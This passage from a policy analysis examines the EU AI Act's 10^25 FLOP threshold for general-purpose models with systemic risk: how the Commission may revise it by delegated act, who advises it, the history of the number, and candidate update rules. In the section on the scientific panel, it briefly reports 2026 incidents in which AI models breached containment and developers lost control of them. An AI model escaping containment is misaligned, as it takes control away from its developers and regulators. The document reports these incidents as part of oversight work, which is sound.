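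The moving standard is the more convincing interpretation based on the wording alone, but it doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute at its release, a much smaller group than Erben and colleagues' 10 to 20.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest that the regulator choose a reference model. Any model that did at least as well on a weighted set of benchmarks would count as having high-impact capabilities. They use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, only as an example, and recommend an update every six months.

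This makes the regulator's choice explicit. It can keep replacing the reference with newer models, which moves the standard, or keep GPT-4o, which fixes the standard and lowers the matching compute threshold over time. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At g = 3, an equally good model would need about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP two years later, less than half the EU's current threshold.

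### Who wants it higher, and who wants it lower?

Like France and Germany, Erben and colleagues favour a higher threshold, and they recommend 10^26 FLOP. That would exclude both of the French company Mistral's models on Epoch AI's list, which are at about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

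The best argument for a higher threshold is based on officials' limited time rather than commercial interest. Erben and colleagues think that the current threshold covers previous-generation models that probably do not pose systemic risk. Reviewing those models leaves officials less time for new models with unfamiliar abilities. The problem is growing. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

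Supporters of a low threshold worry more about missing a dangerous model. Some treaty proposals use thresholds well below 10^25 because they aim to prevent dangerous training anywhere, not just to supervise the leading companies. Their best argument is that a model does not become safe because a better one exists, especially once many developers can build it. Improvements made to a model after training strengthen the case. Heim and Koessler suggest that a regulator could add a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for post-training methods not yet invented. They also think a threshold below the frontier could be justified if society fails to adapt to increasingly capable models.

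Lowering the threshold, however, also brings in older models that developers trained with less efficient methods, and these can be weaker than the models the law originally covered. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, for example, would cover Qwen-2, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A regulator could apply the lower threshold only to models trained after a certain date, but Erben and colleagues think this would complicate the rules considerably. They treat a lower threshold as a last resort and prefer other legal tools once a capability has spread to smaller models.

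Their preference assumes that training compute is still growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, although they acknowledge that the measurements are very uncertain. If efficiency grew faster, they write, the threshold might have to come down. The growth factor for training compute, f, is about 5. Efficiency is growing more slowly than that if its growth factor, g, is 3, but faster if the newer and noisier estimates of 6 and above are right.

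## What may the European Commission change, and by what procedure?

The Commission can change the threshold only under Article 51(3). That article lets it raise the number, probably lower it, and add other tests alongside compute, though the Commission would find it hard to defend dropping compute altogether. An update takes most of a year even if it goes smoothly, so the Act also has ways to correct the classification of individual models.

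### Article 51, paragraph by paragraph

Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act gives two grounds for treating a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Point (b) covers models whose capabilities or impact the Commission decides are equivalent to those in point (a). It can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

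Paragraph 2 contains the only number, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP above which a model is presumed to meet point (a). The legal test is about capabilities, and compute serves as a proxy for them.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the provider of an efficient model could have all the extra duties except that of notifying the Commission. The guidelines state that the duties begin as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities, so they would apply to a model that matched the best ones after only 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. But the guidelines also state that, for now, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses the compute threshold or if it makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

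Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts "to amend the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators", when this is necessary for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art".

The reference to thresholds in paragraph 1 is puzzling because that paragraph doesn't list any. On a narrow reading, the reference is a drafting error and the Commission may change only the 10^25 threshold. On a broader reading, the Commission may also decide what benchmark score counts as a high-impact capability. The broader reading seems more plausible, since a new benchmark would be of little use without a passing score. The guidelines also give it some support. They state that delegated acts are expected to specify the tools for evaluating capabilities, and they do not rule out that such an act could create new grounds for notification.

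### A duty without a deadline

The Act says that the European Commission "shall adopt" updates "when necessary", so updating is a duty, but the Commission judges when that duty arises. The Commission likewise says in its FAQ that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". Its guidelines, however, use the weaker word "empowered", which the Act uses for some other delegated acts that are plainly optional.

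Article 51(3) sets no deadline for the Commission to adopt delegated acts and does not require regular reviews. By contrast, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on overlaps with product-safety law by 2 August 2027. The Commission must also review the AI Act's list of high-risk uses every year, as the European Commission (2025) explains in another FAQ.

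The duty is hard to enforce because it has no deadline. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by missing a fixed deadline for delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. A government that sued over the compute threshold would first have to prove that an update had become necessary. It could point out that 10^25 FLOP is now a fiftieth of the largest known training run. But courts usually give the Commission wide discretion on technical questions, and the Commission could reply that it can still correct the classification of individual models.

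### What a delegated act may change

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a law give the Commission power to supplement or amend that law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Only the legislature may decide essential elements, which the Court of Justice says include choices that require weighing conflicting political interests.

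Parliament and Council treated the threshold as non-essential by explicitly delegating the power to change it, even though it determines which companies carry the heaviest duties. A court would probably accept that for any moderate change, but an extreme change would be more doubtful. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If the systemic-risk threshold were also lowered to 10^23, nearly every general-purpose model would have the duties that legislators meant for the most advanced ones. If it were raised to 10^28, twenty times the compute of the largest known training run, the presumption would not cover any known model.

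Whether the Commission may lower the threshold moderately is harder to judge. The word "amend" covers both raising and lowering it, and the Act's stated reasons for an update could support either. But the guidelines adopt the moving standard for high-impact capabilities, stating that the Commission "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities" and expects the level to change as capabilities increase. On that view, the Commission would need evidence that models trained with 10^24 FLOP match today's best models, and their ability to do what the best models did in 2024 would not be enough. A threshold far below the frontier would also be a weak predictor of capability and risk, and Recital 111 calls for strong ones.

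The guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, which alone can give an authoritative interpretation. If the Court preferred a fixed standard, lowering the threshold would become the natural way for the Commission to use its power.

Article 51(3) doesn't mention formulas, but a rule such as "one tenth of the largest known run" is arguably still a threshold, and it would follow the state of the art more closely than a fixed number would. However, Parliament and Council could object only to the formula, not to the values it later produced. Companies might also complain that they couldn't work out their duties, since the threshold would depend on training runs that their competitors keep secret. A delegated act with a dated schedule, for example one number for 2027 and a higher one for 2028, would largely avoid both problems. Parliament and Council would see all the values before they applied,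 and companies could plan around them.

The Commission can add other measures more easily than it can replace the compute threshold with them. Its power to "supplement" benchmarks and indicators clearly covers additions, so it could adopt something like Hobbhahn and colleagues' comparison with a reference model. Recital 111, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, also lets thresholds take account of how a provider will release a model and how many users the model may affect. But the Commission may only "amend" the threshold in paragraph 2, and that paragraph defines the threshold as an amount of computation. Replacing it with a benchmark score would change the kind of presumption legislators wrote, which probably requires an ordinary amendment to the Act.

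### The conditions in Article 97

The Commission's power to change the threshold by delegated act lasts five years from 1 August 2024, according to the consolidated text of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 97*. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, or by about 1 November 2028. The power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends.

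Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation stops the Commission from making further changes but leaves existing delegated acts in force. The legislature would then have to amend the threshold itself, even to reverse a change that Parliament opposed.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state. It doesn't have to follow their advice, but the consultation lets governments learn what it is planning and warn it that the Council may object. The consultation must follow a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, under which Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as the national experts and can send their own experts to the meetings.

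After adopting the act, the Commission sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act can take effect earlier if both institutions say they will not object. The EU's machinery regulation allows two months, with a possible two-month extension.

Under Article 290, an objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament, including those who don't vote, or a qualified majority in the Council. Neither institution can rewrite the act. If the Commission proposed raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and Parliament preferred 5 × 10^25, Parliament could only accept 10^26 or keep 10^25. This favours the Commission's number as long as most members see it as an improvement on the old one.

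### How long would an update take?

The law sets a time limit only for objections, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines give some idea of how long the earlier stages might take. The public consultation opened on 22 April 2025 and closed a month later, the member states' representatives saw a version on 30 June, and the Commission approved the text on 18 July. The process took just under three months, during which the Commission also changed its proposed compute figure for general-purpose models. But guidelines are not binding, and a delegated act that changed companies' legal duties would probably get more scrutiny.

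The table gives a rough timetable. All the figures except the period for objections are estimates.

| Stage | Smooth case (months) | Slow case (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence and writing a draft | 2 | 4 |
| Consulting national experts and the public | 1 | 2 |
| Revising, translating and adopting the act | 1 | 3 |
| Period for objections | 3 | 6 |
| Publication and entry into force | 1 | 1 |
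| Total | 8 | 16 |

If the Commission started drafting in January 2027, the new threshold would apply from about September 2027 in the smooth case and May 2028 in the slow one.

The appropriate threshold keeps changing while the procedure runs. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold, a threshold that was right at the start is off after eight months by a factor of 2.1 if the aim is to hold capability constant, or 2.9 if the aim is to keep up with the frontier. After sixteen months, the factors are 4.3 and 8.5. Suppose the Commission drafted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because that was a fifth of the largest known run. By the time it took effect, it would be about a fifteenth of the largest run in the smooth, eight-month case and about a forty-third in the slow, sixteen-month case.

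The Commission could correct for this by setting the threshold for the date the act takes effect instead of the date it is drafted, but its forecast could be wrong. If the Commission had assumed in February 2025 that compute would grow fivefold a year, its threshold for September 2026 would have been about twelve times too high relative to the known training runs.

The right to object adds little to the drift. Over three months, the factors are only 1.3 and 1.5, and the first is about the same as the 30% error the Commission accepts in companies' own compute estimates. Far more of the drift happens before anyone starts the procedure. Bertuzzi dates the threshold to 2023, and over three years the same growth rates give factors of 27 and 125.

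### What the 2026 amendment left alone

Changing the number through ordinary legislation isn't always slower. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later. (The European Parliament's research service dates its adoption to 29 May, but official documents point to a later date. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) records the Parliament's vote on 16 June, and the regulation itself is dated 8 July.)

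That speed was unusual. The legislators were hurrying to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems before 2 August 2026, when those duties were due to apply. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A delegated act also has the advantage of dealing with one subject, whereas a proposal to amend the Act invites amendments on many others.

The Omnibus did not change the threshold or the power to update it. Its list of amendments skips from Article 50 to Article 56, so Articles 51 and 52 are unchanged. It also kept the definition of high-impact capabilities and the criteria for designating models.

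Of these provisions, the Omnibus amended only Article 97. The Commission's website marks three of the article's paragraphs as amended, but the changes were needed to add two new powers unrelated to general-purpose models. The earlier text, in activeMind.legal's *Article 97*, has the same five-year period for the threshold, starting on the same day. Parliament and Council could have used the Omnibus to set a new threshold, or at least a date for one, but they left the matter with the Commission.

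### Rebutting the presumption

A threshold that is too low covers models that aren't among the most advanced. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider of such a model can ask for an exemption when it notifies the Commission, but it must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

Under the guidelines, a provider contesting the presumption bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It should submit benchmark results, or forecast results if training isn't finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, design, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far the model's training compute exceeds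 the threshold. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft of the decision and let it respond.

A model notified today that was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is at twice the threshold for the presumption, but used only a twenty-fifth of the compute behind Grok 4. If it also scores well below the leading models on benchmarks, its provider has a good case for rebutting the presumption under the moving standard. Rebuttal can therefore correct much of the error when the threshold is too low, but only one model at a time.

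The guidelines also allow a provider to argue that a model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. This fits the argument in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, that such capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a finding of systemic risk, because the Act defines that risk separately. The definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm that can spread widely. The provider's case is hard to make in practice because the Commission won't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason for exemption. The provider would have to show that something about the model itself makes serious harm unlikely.

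Rebuttal is a poor substitute for raising the threshold if many models need it. The word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected few rebuttals to succeed. Officials have to review each one, work that a higher threshold would reduce. Article 52 sets no deadline for their decision, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. Even after a successful rebuttal, the provider has to notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

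Article 52 also leaves a gap for older models. A provider makes its arguments against classification "with its notification", when the model is new and most likely to be near the frontier. Two years later the model may be far behind, but only providers of models that the Commission designated individually have an express right to reopen the question. For a model classified through the compute threshold, a new threshold may be the clearest way to end that classification.

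### Designating a model below the threshold

If the number is too high, the Commission can designate individual models under Article 51(1)(b). It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya has published in full. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training, or substitutes such as its cost, duration or energy use
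- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

Only one of these criteria is directly about compute. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but the Commission must still weigh all the criteria before deciding whether the model has systemic risk.

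The extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. Six months after the designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new, detailed and objective reasons, and it can ask again six months after any refusal. If the Commission designates a model because the provider failed to give a required notification, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider.

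ESM3, a model that designs proteins, was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because it works with the kind of biological data that Annex XIII mentions.

ESM3 may not count as a general-purpose model. The Commission's indicative test covers models that generate language, images or video, and its guidelines exclude a model built only to simulate weather or physical systems from the Act's definition. A model outside the test can still qualify in exceptional cases if it performs a wide range of distinct tasks, but the Commission would have to accept that work on proteins is wide enough. It would also have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Designation is therefore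 better suited to an efficient language model that falls just below the threshold than to a specialised model with one dangerous skill.

Designation also makes it less risky to raise the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26, the Commission could still designate a worrying model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But it would have to find the model without a compute notification and then justify the decision, whereas under the presumption that work falls on the provider.

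Article 52(4) gives the Commission a separate power to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII, also by delegated act. It could use this power to raise the figure of 10,000 business users or to name particular tests of dangerous capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, deals with the reach criterion. The Commission would still have to decide each case, since new criteria would not classify any model automatically, but they could make its decisions faster and easier to predict. In early 2026 the Commission gave this work a lower priority than a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

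## Who advises the Commission, and what has it done with the power?

The Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states before it changes the threshold. It has several other advisers, including a panel of 60 independent experts, but it can change the threshold without asking them, and it doesn't have to follow anyone's advice. By early December 2026, it had not used the power. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP, and no draft of a delegated act had appeared.

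### The official advisers

| Adviser | Members | Must the Commission consult it on a new threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| National experts | Chosen by each member state | Yes |
| AI Board | One representative per member state | No, but it discusses draft delegated acts |
| Scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | No |
| Advisory Forum | People from industry, civil society and academia, plus EU agencies and standards bodies | No |
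| Joint Research Centre's outside experts | 15 experts, September 2024 to June 2025 | No |

The Act's rules on delegated acts, as published by the European Commission, name only the national experts as advisers, so independent scientists have no guaranteed say. Governments are also represented on the AI Board, according to *Article 65* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The Commission lists discussing draft delegated acts among the Board's main responsibilities. A government that wants a different threshold can therefore argue for it both through its experts and on the Board before the Commission adopts an act, and the Council can still object afterwards.

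Companies and campaigners advise the Commission through the Advisory Forum. Its advice covers a broad range of issues, including technical standards and problems in applying the Act (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The forum has only just begun its work. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

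### The scientific panel

The Act created the scientific panel to support the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel's tasks, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, include helping to develop ways of evaluating capabilities and advising on which models to classify as posing systemic risk. The list doesn't mention revising the threshold, but advice on the threshold would fit easily under classification. The words "in particular" before the list also suggest that it is not exhaustive.

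The panel started late. The Act's provisions on it applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission had invited applications only that June, with a deadline of 14 September. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted at the time that the panel's work was "subject to delay". The Commission appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after applications closed.

Panel members serve two-year terms and may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The European Commission selected them for expertise in areas including compute measurement, so the panel should be able to advise on the threshold. The members include Yoshua Bengio, who supported revising the threshold in 2025, and Marius Hobbhahn, first author on the proposal to compare new models with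 a reference model. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

The panel can examine the threshold without being asked, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* lets members take up tasks on their own initiative. They are paid only for work that the AI Office requests. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions unless this would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. The Commission could ignore a published opinion that the threshold was out of date, but the opinion would give a government suing it for failing to update the threshold much better evidence that an update was necessary.

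The panel may also be able to get better data than the public has. This could help with a review of the threshold, because the public figures on the largest training runs are so incomplete. The member leading a task can ask the AI Office to request documents from a provider if at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, agree. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request whether it is necessary and proportionate. Only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task may see the documents.

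### Qualified alerts

The panel's main formal power is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. A majority of the members, at least 31 of the 60, must agree.

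The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. It can close the alert or, after informing the AI Board, start a process to obtain information from the provider, evaluate the model or request safety measures. An alert can eventually lead the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

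Alerts could identify efficient models below 10^25 FLOP that can go unreported under the notification rules. An alert would not change the threshold for other models, but several justified alerts about models below 10^25 FLOP would be good evidence that the threshold was missing some of the most advanced ones. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to November 2026 do not mention any alerts.

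### What the panel has worked on

Much of the panel's reported work has concerned incidents in which developers lost control of their models. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed the incidents, how well people can monitor new models, and AI systems that help improve AI. The panel later contributed questions when the AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

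The panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, was its first in person. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the areas where it needed scientific advice. Members then discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
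- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

The Commission's notice of the meeting does not mention the compute threshold. The work on evaluations could still be useful for the threshold, because a regulator needs good capability tests to judge which models are the most advanced and how much compute they took.

### The Joint Research Centre's experts

The most detailed advice on the threshold came before the panel existed. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, worked with 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025. Their studies cover the main things the Commission can change by delegated act. Erben and colleagues wrote about the compute threshold, Hobbhahn and colleagues about benchmarks, and Röttger and colleagues about a model's reach, one of the criteria for designation.

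The Joint Research Centre published the compute study, which includes a method for adjusting the threshold, in October 2025. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups, in the study's summary in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission therefore had a worked-out proposal eight months before it appointed the scientific panel. The Centre also helps to run the panel's secretariat, so it could easily pass the earlier work on to the panel.

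Few people work on this question, and their publications often share authors. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the compute study and the earlier paper with Koessler. Jaime Sevilla, another co-author of the study, leads Epoch AI, which produces the most widely used public estimates of training compute. Agreement among these sources on a number is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

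### How 10^25 entered the Act

On 28 November 2023, Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a compromise text of the Act to prepare for negotiations with the Parliament on 6 December. This draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the threshold for the presumption at 10^26 operations. That was ten times the threshold in the adopted Act and the same figure the American executive order had used a month earlier.

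By the end of the December negotiations, the negotiators had lowered the threshold to 10^25. It is unclear why, but the definition of high-impact capabilities may be the reason. The November draft already tied these capabilities to the most advanced models, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of them. Epoch AI estimates that no known model crossed 10^26 until Grok-3 in February 2025.

The negotiators also changed how the same provisions treat business users. Under the November draft, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would have been presumed to have a significant impact on the market, which alone would have been enough to classify it as posing systemic risk. In the final Act, the number of business users is only one of the criteria for designation.

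The power to update the threshold also changed. The draft let the Commission update it by implementing act, which gives member states more involvement. Spain preferred implementing acts for that reason, but told the other governments that it would need to make some concessions to the Parliament, which wanted delegated acts in several places. The final text uses a delegated act, so the Parliament can block a new threshold. It also requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, whereas the draft only allowed it to.

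### Calls for a change in 2025

In a document dated 20 January 2025, before the rules on general-purpose models began to apply, the French government urged the Commission to revise the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The same document called for a "legislative pause" so that the EU could concentrate on helping companies comply with existing laws. France did not want to reopen the Act, and a delegated act would allow the Commission to make the revisions without doing so.

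The French government had a commercial interest in the outcome. Bertuzzi and Comte noted that its economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral AI, which would benefit from a higher threshold.

The Commission did not treat the request as urgent. In March 2025 the AI Office told the AI Board about its planned work under the Act. The minutes, published as the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), mention several sets of guidelines, the code of practice for general-purpose models and the call for panel members, but no review of the threshold. The guidelines that the Commission approved in July also had to keep 10^25, because guidelines cannot amend the Act.

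On 30 July, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to update the threshold and would brief member states on the plan at the AI Board's 18 September meeting. By then Germany had joined France in pressing for a higher threshold. Bengio and the other experts who supported a revision also wanted a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The Act already provided one, and the July guidelines had explained how to use it, so the experts may have wanted an easier or broader procedure.

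It is unclear what the Commission told the governments in September. A Commission notice from 24 October 2025 about an AI Board meeting, reproduced by the transport-technology partnership ERTICO, describes an update on the first months of the rules for general-purpose models but does not mention the threshold. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed the following month, did not include a new threshold.

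### What happened in 2026?

In early February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the rules implementing the Act. The news service MLex obtained the list, and two summaries of it seem to conflict. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) named procedural rules for general-purpose models among the priorities and the criteria for designating a model "with systemic risk" among the lower-priority items. Two days later, a LexisNexis headline summarising MLex's reporting put a review of the compute threshold among the priorities and systemic-risk criteria among the lower-priority items.

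Both accounts can be true because the Commission updates the designation criteria and the threshold under separate powers. It probably intended to review the threshold in 2026 and leave the criteria until later. But this interpretation depends on one leaked document, since LexisNexis relied on MLex and did not confirm the list independently.

A review also doesn't have to end in an update, and in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to one. The Commission made more visible progress on the top item on the February list, a regulation on how it will evaluate models and conduct proceedings that can lead to fines. It drafted the regulation and put it out for consultation, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

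The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 with the old threshold unchanged. Days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models. That is about one employee per model on Epoch AI's list of 33, which omits all models released since mid-2025.

Public debate that autumn focused on enforcement rather than the level of the threshold. On 9 October, Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully. Uuk reports that they also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies declare, including their compute use.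 Without such checks, a company could avoid any threshold by understating its compute.

The AI Board met on 18 November and discussed recent progress in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The European Commission's notice of the meeting, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), does not mention the threshold. Neither that notice nor the one about the scientific panel five days later mentions a designation of any model. Three years after negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold, the Commission had not published a proposal to change it.

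### Why has the Commission not acted?

The Commission hasn't explained the delay in its notices, so the possible reasons have to be inferred from its actions and press reports. The best-supported one is that it had other work to do first. In February it made the procedural rules for enforcement its top priority, and from the summer it also had to deal with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It was also short of resources. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October critics in Europe were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

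A shortage of staff is also a reason to raise the threshold, because officials would then have fewer models to supervise. The Commission would first have to spend time on the delegated act, but the Joint Research Centre's experts had already done much of the technical work.

The scientific panel's late appointment may explain some of the delay before June 2026, since the Commission might reasonably have wanted its new advisers to examine such a consequential threshold. But the Act did not require the Commission to wait, and no public statement links the delay to the appointment. The late appointment also does not explain the following six months, when the panel's published work was on other subjects.

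Another possible reason is legal predictability, which Bertuzzi said in April the Commission would have to balance against keeping up with the market. Companies were then preparing for enforcement in August, and a new threshold could have changed their duties at the last minute. This is a good argument against suddenly lowering the threshold, but a weaker one against raising it, because a higher threshold mostly removes duties. Still, a company that had already paid to comply might feel that raising it gave competitors an advantage.

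Politics may also have made a higher threshold harder to defend. In 2025, France and Germany could present it as relief for European companies. After the incidents of 2026, when campaigners wanted stricter enforcement, it could look like weaker supervision of dangerous models. There is no direct evidence that this influenced the Commission, and the incidents came too late to explain why it did nothing in 2025.

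The Commission may also no longer think an update is necessary. It can exempt individual models above the threshold and designate those below it. Virkkunen's comments in October suggest general confidence in the existing rules, though they were about rogue agents, not the compute threshold. The Commission did have a plan to update the threshold in July 2025, and it has not said that it has changed its mind.

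The scientific panel could raise the subject itself. At the November meeting, members were able to propose topics for future work, which they will discuss with the AI Office. France and Germany could also raise it at the AI Board, which expects to meet again in early March 2027.

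## By what rule should a new value be calculated?

Article 51(3) provides for updates to the threshold but not for automatic adjustment, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Commission could therefore choose a number by judgement, tie it to the largest training run, aim to cover a set number of models, or lower it as training methods improve. Only the last keeps the threshold at the same level of capability. The other three follow the frontier and give similar results as long as the largest runs grow steadily, but they differ more when a company does something unexpected or keeps its figures secret.

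### What did the Joint Research Centre's experts recommend?

The study that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Joint Research Centre recommends that the Commission:

- raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP
- aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models
- review the threshold twice a year, with input from technical experts

Each review should consider how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models have become, and how far algorithmic efficiency has improved. Erben and colleagues don't explain how to weigh these factors against each other, so two careful regulators could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

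The study's editors warn readers not to treat its recommendations as the position of the Commission or of the editors themselves. The authors write that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, before they saw the new reasoning models.

When the study came out in mid-2025, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered only three known models on Epoch AI's estimates (including the later one for Grok 4), far fewer than 10 to 20. The threshold would have had to be about 3.6 × 10^25 to cover the top 10 and about 1.6 × 10^25 to cover the top 20. Those rankings leave out the eight models without an estimate. Even if all eight belonged in the top 20, the 20th model would be at about 3.4 × 10^25, a third of the recommended 10^26.

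The recommendation makes more sense as a forecast. Erben and colleagues want a threshold to stay suitable until the next review, so they would allow in advance for growth in training compute, which means a doubling if reviews are six months apart. Epoch AI's median projection has about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026 and about 30 a year later. If the number grew at a constant percentage rate in between, it would pass 20 in August 2026. On that projection, 10^26 would have met the study's target for about eight months.

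Reviews every six months would also be too frequent for the EU to act on, because a delegated act would take roughly 8 to 16 months on the timetable estimated earlier. A threshold meant to last six months after taking effect would need to allow for 14 to 22 months of growth from the day officials started work. At 4.5-fold growth a year, that is a factor of about 6 to 16 rather than 2.

Erben and colleagues tentatively favour continuous assessment by a dedicated regulatory body over relying on fixed review dates alone. Its staff would build up expertise and could call a review early after a breakthrough. Erben and colleagues accept that this would make the threshold less predictable for companies.

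The study leaves other problems open besides how many models a regulator can examine. It describes the relationship between capability and systemic risk as poorly understood, and experiments on efficiency at the frontier as prohibitively expensive. One open question is therefore whether the regulator could fund smaller experiments that remove or replace one training method at a time.

A more fundamental problem would arise if developers stopped training larger models and instead improved existing ones with post-training that used little compute. Capabilities could then rise while training compute barely changed, and none of the rules below would work well. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025. Transformer has since reported a pause in the growth of pre-training, partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. But it also attributed the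 pause to a shortage of chips, and expected growth to resume.

### The four rules

The simplest rule is a fixed number that a regulator reviews. To allow for growth, the regulator can calculate

T = T_now × f^m

where T_now is the threshold that would be right today, f is the yearly growth factor of the largest runs, and m is the number of years until the next change can take effect.

The result depends heavily on f. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives fivefold annual growth since 2020 for the largest runs. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The largest runs can keep growing at their current rate only if developers devote a larger share of chips to them or run them for longer.

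A relative threshold uses the largest known run directly:

T(t) = k × L(t)

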